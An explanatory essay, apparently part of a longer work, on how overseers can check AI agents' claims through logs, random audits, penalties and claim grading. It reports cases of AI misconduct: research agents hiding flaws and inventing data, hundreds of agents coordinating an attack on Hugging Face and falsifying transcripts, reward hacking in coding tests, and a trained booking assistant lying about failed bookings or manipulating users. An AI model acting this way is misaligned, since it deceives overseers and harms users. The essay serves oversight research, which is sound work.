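In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such records help. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They had a language model judge whether each piece of research had a serious fault, such as a badly chosen dataset or reporting only the best of many results.

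| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The finished paper | 51% | 0.48 |
| The paper, the logs and the code | 74% | 0.75 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best possible score. With the papers alone, the auditor got about half of the verdicts right, which is about what a coin toss would get. With the logs and code, it still got about a quarter wrong. Human auditors might do better or worse.

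One of their experiments shows why the paper is so uninformative. The researchers gave the systems data for a task with two possible answers, after secretly reversing 30% of the answers used for scoring. A program that had learned the true rule perfectly would therefore score exactly 70% on the full test set. In one run, Agent Laboratory's paper reported 71%. The code showed that the system had tested its method on only part of the data, where a score can exceed 70% by chance, but the paper didn't mention this. In another run, the system made up its own dataset because that was faster. The paper left this out too, and its reported score of 66% gave readers no reason to be suspicious.

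An overseer can borrow the idea of a hidden ceiling and look closer at any result above it. But as the second run shows, a result below the ceiling doesn't mean that the agent did what she asked.

Machine-learning papers usually include ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see whether it matters. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that if an AI system invented every ablation result in a paper, a reviewer who saw only the text could not tell. The report therefore calls for reviewing agents that can read the code and the result files.

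People's accounts of their own experiments can also be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One manuscript claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer that read the code found only 68 fixed ones, one for each brain region. The manuscript also claimed to use nine predictors, but the code contained seven. The researchers may have changed the analysis and forgotten to update the text, but the text would mislead readers either way.

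Checking what an agent did can take a long time even when its logs are available. In the study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the main question of each of two unpublished papers. The papers' human authors graded the results and rejected both. The researchers wrote in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong.

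### Reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks that each agent was meant to solve alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed before the company realised its own models were responsible.

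OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to work out what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could establish how the agents had organised themselves and roughly when the attack began.

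Other facts required more inference. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those times from other evidence. They then tested their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

The investigators also had to estimate how much was missing. For their first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily miss agents whose part in it was less obvious. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way because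 the sample was only 100 messages.

The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In about 7% of them, the agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but couldn't rule them out. An action record is ordinarily better evidence than a self-report because the software around the agent writes the record, but much of that advantage is lost if the agent can alter the software.

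Motive was harder to establish than the sequence of events, as in investigations of air strikes. The Decoder's July report repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded in August that they had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Written reasoning is better evidence of motive than a guess from the agents' actions, but it is also a kind of self-report. METR never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

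The most independent evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had its own logs. Its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 actions, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face also reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and METR found that the transcripts were consistent with that date. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers a longer period than METR's report, and outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But OpenAI supplied the data for both reports and set the dates that METR examined, so agreement between them is weaker corroboration than a match with Hugging Face's logs.

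The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, and METR published its report 44 days after the attack ended. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript, excluding wages.

Most of the money went on AI analysts, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read). The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described an agent's plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysts were lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. It judged that a reasonable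 person with enough time would have avoided most of their errors, though nobody could have read all the records in six days.

### A test of AI investigators

*How good are slop-vestigators?* measured how well AI systems do this kind of investigation. The title refers to Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt's description of the Hugging Face inquiry as a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so much on error-prone agents. The test used a different incident, in which OpenAI agents had communicated through an obscure German wiki. Human investigators had already published a report on the incident, along with the wiki's logs.

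The test used 40 findings from the human report, minus two that nobody could have reached from the logs. Twelve models received the logs and a short instruction to work out what had happened and why. Each model had three attempts at each time limit (ten minutes, 30 minutes and two hours). It had to write a report of at most 3,000 words without web access.

Another model, Fable 5.1, graded the reports. Coverage of the 38 findings made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the opening summary made up the other 30%. For each finding the grader gave a mark s between 0 and 1, which the creators converted to

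max(2s − 1, 0)

A vague match marked 0.5 therefore earned nothing, and a good but incomplete one marked 0.8 earned 0.6.

| Model | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

Models usually scored higher with more time. Sol went from 29% with ten minutes to 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours, although Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. Part of Astra's problem was choosing what to include, since its coverage rose by six percentage points, more than any other model's, when the creators asked for a longer report. Opus 5's top result is partly the work of the weaker Opus 4.8, which took over in every two-hour run after Opus 5 refused to continue partway through.

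The scoring has no separate penalty for false statements, so these scores are not accuracy rates. A model could score 50% with a report in which every sentence was true, or with one that mixed the right findings with invented ones. The grader's reliability is also uncertain. Its marks were within 0.1 of the creators' own in 26 of 30 cases, but the creators had seen its marks before settling theirs.

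OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. To test whether the models were protecting their developer, the creators changed the names and other details in the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models still rarely drew that conclusion, and the creators found no statistically significant bias towards a particular company. An overseer who gives the same logs to models from two developers would at least notice such a difference.

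A commenter pointed out that the test leaves out some of the hardest parts of METR's inquiry, such as noticing that the data was incomplete, asking for more and deciding how far to trust it. One of the test's creators agreed, and guessed from experience with coding agents that models aren't good at asking for more information. If METR's team had worked only with the first 285 transcripts, it could have analysed them perfectly and still missed much of what happened.

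### Actions that leave the computer

METR's team had so much evidence because almost everything the agents did took place on computers that kept records. When an agent emails a supplier or orders a laboratory test, its log shows only that it sent a message and perhaps that it received a response, and someone else has the rest of the evidence.

| Sentence in the report | What the agent's log shows | Whose record to ask for | What may still be unknown |
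|---|---|---|---|
| "I emailed the order to the supplier" | The agent submitted a message for sending | The mail server's, which shows whether the supplier's server accepted it | Whether anyone read it |
| "The sales manager promised Thursday" | The agent started a call and received a transcript | The phone service's, if it made a recording | Whether she can keep the promise |
| "The laboratory found that the compound works" | The agent sent a request and received a file of results | The laboratory's, including the measuring instrument's original files | Whether the tube contained what its label says |

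The transcript of a call needs particular care. If the agent spoke through a voice service, another AI system probably transcribed the sales manager's words, and it may have written "Thursday" when she said "Tuesday". An overseer can avoid relying on either system by asking the phone service for the audio.

Laboratory work is slower to check. Luo and colleagues mention Robin, an AI system that proposes possible drugs and analyses the results of experiments that human researchers carry out. As with Kosmos's mouse data, the overseer can't learn how the laboratory ran the experiment by rerunning the analysis. She can ask for the instrument files, the sample labels and the notebook, and have someone remeasure a leftover sample. A second laboratory could repeat the whole experiment, which might take months. If it got the same result, she would have good evidence that the drug works, but she still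 wouldn't know whether the first laboratory had followed the procedure it described.

If the wholesaler rings the supplier, she should ask an open question such as "What did you arrange with us this week?", so that the answer has to come from the supplier's own memory or records. If she asks, "You did promise Thursday, didn't you?", a busy sales manager may simply agree. She should also call a number she already has, because the agent may have called the wrong company and copied that company's number into its report. For future orders, she could ask suppliers to send confirmations to a mailbox that the agent can read but can't write to or delete from.

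## Deciding what to check, how long to wait and what to do meanwhile

Few overseers can afford to ring every supplier and ask every laboratory for its notebook. Suppose a trading company's agents make 1,000 claims in three months, and a manager sorts them by what each would cost to check:

| Claims | Number | Cost per check | Delay | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact claims, such as invoice totals | 800 | $0.20 | Minutes | $160 |
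| Event claims with public traces, such as a ship's arrival | 150 | $30 | One day | $4,500 |
| Offline event claims, such as a factory inspection | 50 | $600 | Two months | $30,000 |

Checking everything would cost $34,660, and 87% of that would go to the 50 offline claims. With $5,000, the manager could check all 800 artifact claims, 60 of the claims with public traces and five of the offline ones, for $4,960. If she checked the cheapest claims first, she could check 950 for $4,660, but the remaining $340 wouldn't pay for a single offline check. She could report that she had checked 95% of the claims, but an agent could invent all 50 factory inspections with no risk of getting caught.

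Counting checks also ignores how much a false claim would cost. If a claim has probability q of being false, and relying on it would then lose the company D, a check that finds the truth in time saves qD on average. The check is worth buying if qD is more than its price. Suppose the manager makes these rough estimates:

| Claims | Number | Chance of being false | Loss if false | Average saving per check | Cost per check |
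|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 800 | 5% | $20 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Public traces, high stakes | 60 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | $30 |
| Public traces, low stakes | 90 | 10% | $100 | $10 | $30 |
| Offline, high stakes | 5 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $600 |
| Offline, low stakes | 45 | 20% | $1,000 | $200 | $600 |

Starting with the cheapest checks would save $13,700 on average. Spending $4,960 on the artifact claims and the 65 high-stakes event claims would save $62,800. But if she picked the 60 and the five at random, she would save about $11,900, less than by starting with the cheapest. The other 135 checks would cost $29,700 and save $9,900, so on these figures she shouldn't buy them even if she had the money.

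A two-month check saves nothing if the company has already acted on the claim. For each high-stakes offline claim, the check saves $9,400 after its own cost, so waiting 60 days is worthwhile if the delay costs the company less than about $157 a day. If the delay costs more, she should act without the result and limit the damage in other ways.

### Choosing claims by the harm they could do

Fact-checkers face a similar choice, with far more false claims in circulation than they can examine. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a method that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying since 2024. It came out of a study of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, which compared those that had contributed to harm with similar ones that hadn't. The fact-checker asks three questions in order:

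1. Would people who believed the claim misunderstand something important? A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane still gives readers the right idea of what happened.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm? A damaging consumer boycott takes thousands of believers, but a single believer attacked a Washington pizza restaurant over a false story about child abuse there.
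3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The trading company's manager can ask what the company would do differently if a claim were false, and who could act on the claim before anyone checks it. She should also watch for an exception to the second question. Cunliffe-Jones found that some falsehoods do harm even though nobody believes them, as when a wrong number becomes part of a bureaucratic process. An invoice total that goes straight into a payment system carries the same risk.

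Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the 2024 trial and concluded that the method can help fact-checkers concentrate on the most urgent claims. Nobody has independently compared its predictions with what later happened, and Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different users to judge consistently. The study started from claims that fact-checkers already knew to be wrong, so the method helps with D but not with q, for which the manager needs her own record of how often each type of claim has turned out to be false.

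She shouldn't let the agents tell her which claims matter. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. In one version, a checker mostly tests the parts the model calls important. Each test uses a small sample, so even an honest report loses some points to chance, and a model can avoid that loss by calling a part unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its score reported that 37% of the parts had no influence when they had some. When the checker reserved 10% of its budget for tests that ignored the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful.

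### How large a penalty do random audits need?

The manager therefore has a reason to check some low-stakes claims at random. Her estimates treat the chance of a false claim as fixed, but it could rise if agents learn that nobody checks small claims about factories. She can also learn things from random audits that she can't learn from quick checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete record of a model's training can't show which accepted answers are wrong if the only verdicts in it come from the verifier that accepted them, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were right.

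Suppose a false claim gains an agent g if nobody catches it and costs the agent L if somebody does, and the overseer audits each claim with probability p. On average, a lie earns (1 − p)g − pL. If an honest report earns nothing extra, lying doesn't pay when

pL ≥ (1 − p)g

At an audit rate of 50%, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain. At 10% it has to be at least nine times the gain, and at 1%, 99 times. Ten per cent of the manager's $5,000 is $500, which doesn't buy one offline check. If she saved it over two quarters, she could audit one randomly chosen offline claim out of about 100.

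*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives the same condition for AI agents that negotiate with each other, and adds the effort of producing each report. An agent that invents a phone call saves the effort of making one, so the saving belongs on the right-hand side and makes the necessary penalty larger. The printed formula mistakenly swaps the two effort terms.

The condition above also assumes a perfect auditor. Suppose instead that an audit exposes a false claim with probability d and wrongly condemns a true one with probability f. Honest agents then sometimes pay the penalty too, and the condition becomes

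p(d − f)L ≥ (1 − pd)g

With p = 10%, d = 80% and f = 5%, the penalty has to be about 12 times the gain. If the auditor can only ask a busy sales manager what she remembers, d might be 50% and f 10%, which raises the required penalty to about 24 times the gain. If the auditor is as likely to condemn a true claim as a false one, no penalty is large enough.

The overseer can estimate d by planting claims she knows are false. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes something similar for people who label data with an AI assistant's help and may simply copy its answers. On some tasks the assistant gives a wrong answer on purpose, and people who get the right answer anyway earn a bonus.

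Random audits can also miss every false claim. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI providers, points out that the number of audits needed depends on how common false claims are and how sure the overseer wants to be, but hardly on the total number of claims. If 10% of claims are false and audits are perfect, 29 random audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one, whether the agents made a thousand claims or a million. If five of the 50 offline claims are false, five random audits have only a 42% chance of finding one.

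### Do models respond to penalties?

The audit condition assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties, but AI models often don't. Bańka and Chudziak had one copy of GPT-4.1 play a trader and another play a risk manager who audited 30% of the trader's proposals. In three versions they varied the trader's gain from an approval and its penalty for getting caught:

| Gain | Penalty | Does the penalty meet the condition at 30%? | Approved proposals that broke the rules |
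|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 0.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of audits for the trader's good behavior, but the trader behaved almost as well when it stood to gain from lying. In their main experiment, bad approvals stayed below 1% even with no audits. The trader's existing habits may explain the result better than deterrence does.

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told 11 leading models of the time that they would earn one point for a right answer, get nothing for "I don't know", and lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 99% sure. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, yet got more than 10% of the questions wrong. The wording of the instructions can matter more than the stakes. *Abstention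 Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments in which telling models they could decline, or adding an "Unknown" option, changed their behaviour considerably. Models can also follow an incentive when the payoffs are calculated for them. Zhang and colleagues found that real models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff when a table listed the payoffs, but did so much less often when given only a description of the audit rule.

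Penalties work better when developers apply them during training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. The model got about 15% wrong with no penalty. It got fewer than 2% wrong with penalties between 1 and 5, but declined most of the hard puzzles. It declined every puzzle when the penalty was 20. An overseer who uses a very large penalty to make up for rare or unreliable audits could end up with an agent that reports nothing.

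Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested random audits during training. Their model wrote programs and could cheat by supplying its own test function, which the automatic check would run. Cheating successfully earned 3 points more than an honest failure, and getting caught earned 3 points less, so g and L were equal. Audits with the problem's real tests covered a third of the programs that passed the automatic check. At that rate, the penalty should have been twice the gain to deter cheating, and the random audits failed to deter it. Near the end of training, 46% to 56% of attempts were cheating, compared with 53% without audits.

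When Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passes first, cheating fell to almost nothing, with about half as many checks and no larger penalty. The training method compared 16 attempts at the same task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average, so a successful cheat had the most influence when few other attempts in its group passed. The condition is thus only a rough guide to training, where g varies from one attempt to the next. L is also limited, because the method rescales each group's scores. If one attempt out of 16 is penalised, its rescaled score can't fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. The strong check in these experiments was also quick and reliable, unlike most checks on offline events.

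### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that developers will have to set a budget for checking each action, and that the budget will determine how subtle a fault they can detect. A dangerous action by an early advanced model would be unlikely to escape an inspection that used the whole project's money, but it could easily escape one that used a realistic share. Researchers might manage a few excellent judgments, slowly and at great expense, but not a fresh set every time the model changes. If more capable models learn from fewer examples, Shlegeris suggests, developers may do best with far fewer and much more expensive labels than they use now. (A label here is an overseer's verdict that developers use in training.)

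Mallen and Belrose measured this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They trained a model to answer yes-or-no questions, pricing a correct label at $1 and a less reliable label from a small model at $0.10. Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best with $256 to $512, and buying only correct labels worked best with $1,024 or more. Cheap labels moved the model roughly toward the right answers, but after enough of them, an extra dollar helped more when spent on correct labels. Larger models also seemed to need fewer labels, as Shlegeris had suggested they might.

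Cheap labels can do more harm when the model in training learns to exploit the labeller's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as a cheap grader. The marks from this grader rose sharply during training, but a panel of stronger graders found much less improvement. A more expensive training grader reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

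Developers can also use a few good labels to correct many cheap ones. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a classmate's suggested answer, which was right only 30% of the time. The cheap score partly rewarded copying the classmate. Training on that score alone cut the model's accuracy from 82% to 32%. Wang then checked a random 5% of answers properly and gave each checked answer the score

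cheap score + (true score − cheap score) ÷ 0.05

Suppose 20 wrong answers each have a rough score of 0.9 and a true score of 0. On average, one of them gets a full check, and its corrected score is 0.9 − (20 × 0.9) = −17.1. The other 19 keep their 0.9, so the average over all 20 is 0, which is the true average. Replacing the checked answer's score with 0 would leave the average at 0.855. With the full correction, the model reached 98% accuracy, the same as when Wang checked every answer.

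Such large corrections make training erratic, because the result depends heavily on which answers are checked. In one of Li and colleagues' two environments, training with a correction of this type ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate than training that audited the groups with the fewest passes. Wang's true scores also came from a program that could check any answer immediately. For an offline event, the 5% of true scores might take two months to arrive.

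### Eight updates before the first answer

If a developer updates a model every week and a check takes 60 days, the model goes through eight updates before the first result comes back. That result is about a claim made by a version the developer has already replaced. If the model makes 50 offline claims a week, more than 400 are awaiting a verdict at any time.

Experiments on training with old data give mixed results. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that training on answers from older versions of a model slowed its early progress. A method in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% whether the model that wrote the answers was refreshed every eight updates or every 128. But each update in these experiments is one small adjustment to the model, and a weekly update may contain thousands of these adjustments.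 Every answer also had an automatic score. When a claim about an event takes a long time to check, the developer has to act before there is a score. She can leave the claim out of training or use a provisional verdict, which may reinforce a mistake.

Delay also makes human checking more expensive. By Catalini and colleagues' formula, a 60-day check costs 60 times as much as a one-day check by the same expert. In the trading company's example it costs only 20 times as much, because the price leaves out liability during the wait. The economic model behind the formula also sets a ceiling on what anyone would pay to have a task checked. When agents can do a task cheaply but checking it costs more than the ceiling, the model predicts that firms will be tempted to use the work unchecked. The risk during the wait also depends on what the firm does with the claim, and an overseer can often reduce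 that risk.

### Using claims that nobody has checked

Intelligence services have long had to use reports they couldn't confirm. Under a system that NATO countries use, an analyst gives the source a letter, from A for reliable to E for unreliable, and gives the information a number, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge. Grading the two separately matters because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

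Suppose audits have confirmed 19 of an agent's last 20 reports of phone calls, and it now says that a supplier promised delivery on Thursday. The manager might grade the claim B3 (usually reliable source, possibly true information). If the supplier's order system also shows Thursday, she could improve the grade to B2. She should keep a separate letter for each type of work, since an agent that reads invoices well may still misreport calls. When the developer replaces the underlying model, she should reset the letter to F until she has audited some of the new version's reports.

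The grades don't measure how likely the goods are to arrive, and vague words are a poor substitute for a number. In 1951 US analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence standards now define "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. Under these standards, analysts must also not put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgment in the same sentence. The manager could write: "Delivery on Thursday is likely, at about 70%. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because it rests on the agent's account of one call."

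News organisations use attribution for much the same purpose. A careful reporter who can't confirm a claim says who made it and adds that the newsroom couldn't verify it. Likewise, "The agent reports that the supplier promised Thursday" gives the reader less false assurance than "Delivery is on Thursday."

The manager can then choose an action that she can undo. Suppose an agent reports that a factory passed inspection, and the company is about to pay $50,000 for its goods. If there is a 20% chance that the report is false, paying now risks an average loss of $10,000. If a bank will hold the money for a $500 fee until the goods arrive and pass a check, the company can go ahead without waiting two months for someone to verify the inspection. When no reversible action is available, the company may have to wait. For example, it can't take back medicine that patients have already swallowed.

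Each unchecked claim also needs a review date, a person responsible for it, and a note of the evidence that would settle it. For Thursday's delivery, the review is on Thursday evening and the evidence is the warehouse's delivery book. A claim about a phone call should be reviewed before the phone company deletes its records. If the date passes without evidence, the manager should lower the claim's grade or stop relying on it. Otherwise, it may come to look established just because nobody has challenged it.

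### Do the grades survive being repeated?

One objection to grading claims is that people soon repeat them as facts, as happened before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002, a classified US estimate said "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs." The public version dropped "We judge that". In 2004, a US Senate committee concluded that removing such caveats had misrepresented the analysts' views to the public. The estimate was wrong, but with the caveat, readers would have known that it was a judgment.

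Analysts can lose the distinction between source and information even earlier, when they assign the grades. A US Army study in the 1960s found that the number usually matched the letter, so information from a B source tended to get a 2. The manager can reduce this problem by having one person grade the source and another grade the information without seeing the letter.

AI agents can also lose a grade when one summarises another's report for a third. Software can help by storing the grade in its own field beside the claim, and by blocking payment when the field is empty or the grade is too low. Any conclusion that depends on several claims should show the weakest grade among them. People can still leave out the grade when they repeat a claim, for example by reading "B3" on a screen and telling a customer only that the goods will arrive on Thursday.

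The company should therefore also record who received each claim, so that it can warn them if a check fails. News agencies do this by sending "kill" notices to tell their clients to stop using an item. In March 2024 several agencies withdrew an official photograph of the Princess of Wales after noticing signs of editing, but it had already appeared around the world. A recall can stop further use of a false claim, but it can't reverse a payment or decision already made. A few claims could cause that kind of harm, and the manager should withhold those until the check comes back rather than send them out with a low grade.

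## How training can teach a model to exploit facts that are slow to check

A manager can hold back a risky claim for two months while someone visits the factory, but a developer training a model has to score thousands of attempts in each round, usually within minutes or hours. If an answer takes longer than that to check, its score depends on how it looks at the time. Training then favours answers that look true when they are scored, even if nobody wanted that and the model has no intention of deceiving anyone.

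Suppose a developer trains a booking agent on customers' ratings. Sometimes the airline's system returns an error that the customer can't see. The agent can report the failure or reply "Your flight is booked."

| Reply after a failed booking | What the customer believes when rating it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| An honest error message | The booking failed | 0.2 |
| A false "booked" | The booking succeeded | 1 |
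| A false "booked" | The agent gave false information | −1 |

If p is the chance that the customer discovers the truth before rating the agent, a lie earns on average

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Lying earns more on average than the 0.2 for honesty whenever p, the chance that a customer checks before rating, is below 0.4. If one customer in ten looks for a confirmation email before giving a rating, lying earns 0.8 on average, four times as much as honesty. This is the audit condition again, with a gain of 0.8 and a loss of 1.2 compared with the honest reply. But here p depends on when customers find out. They will all learn the truth at the airport, after their ratings have already gone into training.

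The same rewards would discourage a lie about an artifact. If the agent falsely reports that a program passes its tests, and software runs those tests before anyone gives a rating, p is close to 1 and the lie earns about −1. A model could therefore learn to report accurately on programs but not on bookings. The overseer could then infer little about the accuracy of its booking reports from its good record on programs.

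Training can teach the agent to do this without the agent reasoning about it. Suppose it initially writes a false "booked" after 1% of failures, perhaps because most of the conversations it learned from ended with a booking. If each round of training doubles the odds of the better-rewarded reply, that share rises to 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. Training couldn't reinforce the false "booked" if the agent never wrote it, but a model that produces varied text will rarely have a rate of exactly zero.

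### Training on what the rater can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this concern into a theory of RLHF with raters who see only part of what happened. Let s be the full history of an episode, including any hidden errors, and let G(s) be its true value to the rater. She sees only the observations O(s), and from these she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each history s′ that might have produced them. The episode's value as it looks to her is

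G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum runs over all the possible histories. Suppose a real booking is worth 1 to a customer, an admitted failure 0 and a concealed failure −1. If she reads "booked" and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is true, the episode looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the booking actually failed, she has overestimated its value by 1.8.

A policy is a model's way of choosing what to do. Lang and colleagues write J for the average true value that a policy achieves and J_obs for the average value as it looks to the rater. They show that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs. They then define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong, compared with the policy that is truly best:

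- In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy's results by more on average, and J_obs is higher.
- In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy's results by less on average, but J is lower.

Overjustification, the less familiar problem, means spending too much effort showing an overseer what was done. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor ends up better informed, but the hour could have been put to better use. Similarly, an agent whose overseer distrusts short reports might call a supplier three times to collect confirmations the overseer doesn't need. Demanding more evidence of events can therefore waste time that the agent could spend on the task.

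Their theorem concerns cases where the truly best policy doesn't look best, and the policy that looks best isn't truly best. If each history always produces the same observations, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason follows from an identity:

J_obs = J + average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. Its average overestimation minus its average underestimation must therefore be larger than the best policy's. This means that its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification, or both.

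The theorem assumes a simplified rater who tends to choose the option that looks better to her, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Her beliefs don't account for what the model has learned to do. If she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear, but no real rater has that knowledge. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases in which the agent tells the rater what happened, so the theory fits a hidden error log better than an invented phone call. An agent that can write its own evidence has more ways to raise J_obs, so leaving these cases out probably makes the problem look smaller than it is.

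In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can suppress any error messages. If the log has no record of the second installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater is trusting, hiding errors is the better strategy for the agent. In simulations, agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted. In another example, a successful installation produces no message, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence teaches the agent to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

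Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the learning algorithm for what the rater couldn't see. In four test cases where ordinary RLHF had learned a bad policy, the corrected version found the best one in three, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons between logs could show how differently the rater would value the two. She would need to see something else, such as the commands the agent had run.

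### The 2024 booking experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a situation much like the booking example. They prepared 12,800 opening conversations about flights, hotels, restaurants and events. In each, a user asked for a booking and supplied the details, and the assistant's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant then replied, and a second copy of the model played the user and rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

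After each round, the researchers trained the assistant to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the bottom-rated sixteenth. This selection is so strong that if only one conversation in 16 contained a lie, and those conversations received the highest ratings, every conversation the assistant was trained to imitate in that round would contain a lie.

The assistant had already been through safety training and at first showed almost none of this behaviour. Within a few rounds, it was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. All three replies avoided the low ratings that users tended to give when the assistant admitted an error.

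Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They let it see the failed tool calls and told it explicitly that hiding errors was deceptive. The assistant stopped learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking. A checker can confirm with the airline that "Your flight is booked" is false, but a checker who looks only for false statements will pass "Are you sure you want to go?" because it isn't a claim.

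Adding ordinary safety training to the mixture didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the problem had gone away.

In a separate therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, yet the model learned to recognise them and treat them differently, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. In a variant where half the users were vulnerable, it could learn to identify them by a clue as arbitrary as their favourite colour. Bookings differ because no user can see the tool calls. But if a model can learn to change its behaviour based on a user's favourite colour, it can probably also learn to behave differently on tasks that are rarely checked.

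The experiment shows what training can do under favourable conditions, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in products, because the booking tool always failed and the users were simulated. The models are also old, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, which found that RLHF could lead models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

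### Claims whose truth the model doesn't know

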